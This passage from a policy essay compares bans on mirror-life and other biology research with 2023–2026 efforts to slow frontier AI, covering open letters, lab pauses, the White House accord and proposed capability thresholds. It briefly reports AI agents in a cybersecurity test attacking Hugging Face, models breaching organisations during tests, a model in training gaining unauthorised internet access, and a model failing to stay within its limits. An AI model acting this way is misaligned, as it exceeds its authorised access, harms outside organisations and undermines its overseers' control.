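According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report that accompanied the warning concluded that well-intentioned research would probably create mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. This conclusion is close to the pursuit claim, but it allows that a warning could change the outcome.

Mirror bacteria were a fascinating, publicly funded research problem, but some of the scientists best able to work on them stopped. That restraint has held so far, although Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet problems implies that they would have gone ahead. Mirror life is therefore the clearest current test of whether scientists will give up a technology once they recognise the danger.

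Mirror life is a much easier test of restraint than advanced AI would be, because the scientists who stopped gave up little. They were at least a decade from success, saw few practical benefits and could continue with related work. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala has her laboratory, reported in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could grow and divide for a few generations. Such research is valuable in itself, but it also brings mirror life closer. The Singapore scientists add that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably reduce the time needed to create mirror life.

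It is also unclear whether everyone has stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, says that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that some scientists may pursue this despite the risks. Those laboratories may since have dropped the goal. But the claim that all such work has ended is based on what scientists have told one another, and no inspector has checked it.

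### Why some bans are easier to keep

The bans differ in what a scientist could gain by breaking them and in how easily others would notice.

| | Gain from going ahead | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Professional norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Large and quick | Few laboratories at first, soon many | Good, since researchers wanted to publish | Strong but temporary |
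| Human cloning | Slow for states, quick for a few parents | Specialists in many countries, with a high failure rate | Fairly good, since it needs many women | Very strong, with laws in many countries |
| Heritable editing | Small now, perhaps large later | Thousands of laboratories, with help from a clinic | Poor before a birth | Strong, with one known breach |
| Mirror life | Scientific fame, few practical benefits | Nobody yet | Poor, since early steps resemble useful research | Strong but new |

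The size of the gain fits the outcomes best. Recombinant DNA promised large and quick rewards, and biologists resumed work within months. The other three have offered much less to anyone who went ahead, and the bans have mostly held. This only weakly supports Barnett and colleagues' rule, because biologists had also decided they could manage the dangers of recombinant DNA before they resumed work. If the early experiments had killed people, biologists might have kept the pause despite the rewards.

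The number of laboratories able to do the research matters less than one might expect. More laboratories can do heritable genome editing than any of the other research in this section, yet only one breach of the norm against it has been confirmed. Most scientists want jobs, grants and the respect of their colleagues, and a scientist who breaks a strong norm could lose all three. He Jiankui, who was responsible for the confirmed breach, seems to have expected fame and miscalculated.

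Norms of this kind do little to restrain someone who works in secret and does not want credit. Joy argued that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. By that standard, a ban on mirror life will be hard to verify, and RAND expects few reliable warning signs before the first organism exists. Maas observed in his Verfassungsblog essay that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable along the way. Mirror life also has a long path to completion, but medicines made from mirror molecules may be profitable well before anyone can build a mirror organism. John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, told *Noema* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that was completely safe.

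Funding rules, ordinary criminal law and the disapproval of colleagues have kept breaches of these bans rare, without the totalitarian control that Kurzweil feared. But a ban on mirror life might have to work perfectly. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and other scientists could restore the norm afterwards, whereas a single escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall. If the chance that somebody creates one is 1 per cent a year, the ban has a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. At 5 per cent a year, that falls to 21 per cent.

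RAND recommends that the United States lower that annual risk by working with other scientific powers, especially China, on open research, shared risk assessments and monitoring. It advises against secrecy because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and against a pact limited to allies because that could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

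## What AI developers and governments did when slowing was proposed

The biologists who gave up mirror life were at least ten years from making it. But AI developers already had products on sale and rivals a few months behind them when people asked them to slow down between 2023 and 2026. Their responses are the closest thing so far to a test of Vinge's prediction that progress would continue even if every government feared it. The test is imperfect because the governments were not the ones who were afraid. By the autumn of 2026, several heads of leading AI companies wanted a slower pace, but the American president did not.

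### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk was among the signatories. No laboratory announced a pause and no government ordered one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

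Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may have followed the letter's terms for a few months without agreeing to them. The gap in training is evidence of restraint only if the company would otherwise have been training.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the laboratories were right to ignore the letter. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. His point is reasonable for research on the models themselves, but governments and companies could have used the six months to work out how to verify a pause. Three years later, many of Amodei's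 employees complained that nobody had done this work.

The letter's failure is weak evidence for Vinge's claim. Nothing required laboratories to comply, and one that stopped had no assurance that the others would stop too, as in a stag hunt.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is close to Vinge's, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one set the pace.

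This is better evidence for his prediction than the 2023 letter. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, had built much of its reputation on caution, and dropped the commitment as the models approached the abilities it was written for. But the new rule still leaves room for a company to stop if it is well ahead, which implies that competition constrains followers more than leaders.

In June, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The proposal offered few specifics beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did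 not think the call was genuine. He said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep going at full speed.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach had shaken even Altman, who said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

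That month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might push AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

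John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. This is a sensible reason in a stag hunt, since a public list of names from rival companies makes it a little easier for each company to expect the others to hold back.

The request was modest. Mowshowitz supported it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but pointed out that it asks for mechanisms for future use and does not ask anyone to change the pace now. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to slow it if they are to survive.

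### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described OpenAI's appeal for outside help. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach.

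In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

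Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. As Amodei defined it, pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

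The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed that development should slow. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and warned against control by a few organisations. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives. Mark Zuckerberg was the main dissenter among the heads of the large developers. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

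Zuckerberg's reply deserves more credit than it got. A general slowdown may add little if each company delays any model that seems unsafe. But that holds only if every company applies a similar standard, and the company that is behind faces the most pressure to relax its standard.

The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that companies racing for market share would produce the worst outcomes. He objected to letting Amodei set the pace, writing that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection also affects what the replies can prove, because if everybody slows down together, the leader stays ahead and may give up nothing by calling for a joint slowdown. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes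 that Anthropic was also a large customer for Musk's data centres.

The same article reports that Altman told *Fortune* OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying that doing so would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. But a month earlier its finance chief had been speaking of 2027 as the earliest date, so OpenAI may have given up little by waiting.

### What the governments did

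In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the agreement among the companies a rare moment but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration. The most powerful was the White House. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reported that Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". In late September, according to CBS News and the Associated Press, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to stifle AI.

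The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper quoted by Alberto, also criticized Amodei's proposal, describing it as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. There were some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips.

After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a dialogue on what the American side called superintelligence. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. Neither country promised to slow AI development. The reporting channel could still help, since each side would learn about some dangers from the other.

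On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it morally binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

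Clark had predicted in October 2025 that "there will surely be some crisis" and that a public crisis would let policymakers attempt more ambitious measures. The July attack was a crisis of a kind, although it hurt nobody. An accord followed in Washington, but companies can leave it at will. This outcome is consistent with von Neumann's expectation that people would accept a ban only after a disaster, but also with the simpler explanation that Trump did not think AI was very dangerous.

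Vinge predicted that AI progress would continue even if governments feared it and tried to stop it. No major government tried to stop it between 2023 and 2026, so progress in those years does not show that a determined government would fail.

### What the companies stopped

While governments declined to act, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work on their own.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long |
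|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber-security evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No length published |
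| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported |
| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next model, and release of some advanced models | At least six weeks for the training |

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that it was slowing the release of new models. The pause seems to have set OpenAI back little. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run and two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic, its closest competitor, was also holding back. *Improving our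 alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, disclosed the halts in the second row of the table, a month after the company had revealed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. It began after a model in training gained unauthorised access to the internet on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause nearly all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure and did not say how long the pause had lasted, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

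Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its limits. This is a clearer case of a company giving something up, because customers would have paid for the model. But an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about its customers and its legal bills might have made the same choice.

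While OpenAI held its model back, its rivals' releases took some of the market. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic announced two new models on 9 November. A company usually starts training a model months before releasing it, so these releases do not show that Google sped up because others had paused, and the effect of Anthropic's November delay on its position would appear only in 2027.

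### Six weeks and fourteen days

Unlike the other delays, Anthropic's was not prompted by an incident. The company postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive part of building a language model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to make the model behave more reliably and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees off improving its models and onto work such as alignment.

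IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the halt and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he expects the smaller projects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it gave up as much as half. A company that delays on its own takes a risk, so the delay is better evidence of restraint than any call for everybody to slow down. It also partly answers Giansiracusa. Still, it fits Anthropic's February policy, under which the company might pause when it was well ahead.

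Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters, which compared this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every company.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that 14 days was so inadequate it left him nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

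Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 12 weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei said would make a real difference. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is about what he asked for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because engineers can keep working with older models while they wait.

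Amodei puts the leading American companies six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones at most. An American law that delayed its companies by 12 to 18 months could erase that lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or export controls held them back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports and agrees with Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That answer is convincing for a delay of a few months but much less so for one of 18 months.

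In the second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and it assumes that authoritarian states would not stop too. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz objects that by racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic draws other companies into the race.

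### The money

Spending kept rising throughout. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from the year before. Much of this pays for data centres that serve customers, so the total does not measure spending on training. Investors also stayed interested during the pauses. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. UA.News reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay. Parekh noted that its shares then rose about 8 per cent in early trading.

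One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish a company for waiting six weeks. They may have seen the delay as a sign of strength, or expected the proposed laws to burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself.

A short pause costs little partly because the chips can be used for other work. In September, Siddiqui reported, OpenAI had so little spare computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. If it paused training, it could earn money by using those chips to serve existing customers. A halt of several years would cost more, because investors who pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres expect better models to fill them. Their losses would grow every month without a better model.

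### Why other AI systems are dropped

OpenAI and Anthropic said they stopped for safety and security reasons, and outsiders have little way of knowing what else influenced them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations drop more ordinary AI systems. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which somebody abandoned a system. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy, contributed to 81 of them.

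These cases may overstate the role of ethics, because 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners dropped them and the database collects controversies. A system that someone quietly cancelled for lack of money would seldom appear in it. To find such cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 who qualified described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, often before release, and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should not have. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of these 17 cases, while development difficulties, such as poor data or weak performance, played a part in 14. One organisation was building a language model to compete with industry and abandoned it after an evaluation.

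The survey is very small, its respondents volunteered, and none of its cases resembles a leading laboratory halting its best model. It does suggest that when AI systems never appear, it is more often because they failed or ran out of money than because someone had ethical objections. Most such cases would not count as restraint under the definition used for nuclear power and geoengineering.

Chappidi and Singh also found that abandonment often does not last. They excluded many incidents because the owner had brought the system back or moved it. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents said their organisations would probably return to a project if they had more time or staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses were also temporary by design, and both companies still mean to build the technology they delayed.

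### A halt by everyone

The events of 2026 show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks on its own judgement and survive. No group of leading developers has tried to stop together for longer, so a lasting joint halt remains untested.

Antitrust law is one obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break it. Amodei asked for government help with this. Altman replied that companies can begin work on shared safety standards without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. He is probably right about standards for testing, but an agreement to delay products would be much riskier legally.

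Companies would also have to agree on when to stop. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces OpenAI's proposal to an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November. Developers would set a series of capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. This contrasts sharply with Altman's earlier remark that technology happens because it is possible.

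OpenAI proposed to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but two companies can compare results only if they use the same text and divide it into words the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far better at practical tasks without improving its perplexity, which may be why OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

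The last difficulty is trust. OpenAI complained that it was making serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As a first step, it began publishing its own progress in perplexity. That helps rivals see whether OpenAI is keeping its word, but also shows them how close the race is, which could tempt them to take more risks. Evaluators inside each company could confirm that training had stopped while keeping the models' performance private. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators and OpenAI has promised to, but a joint halt would also need them at Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese companies.
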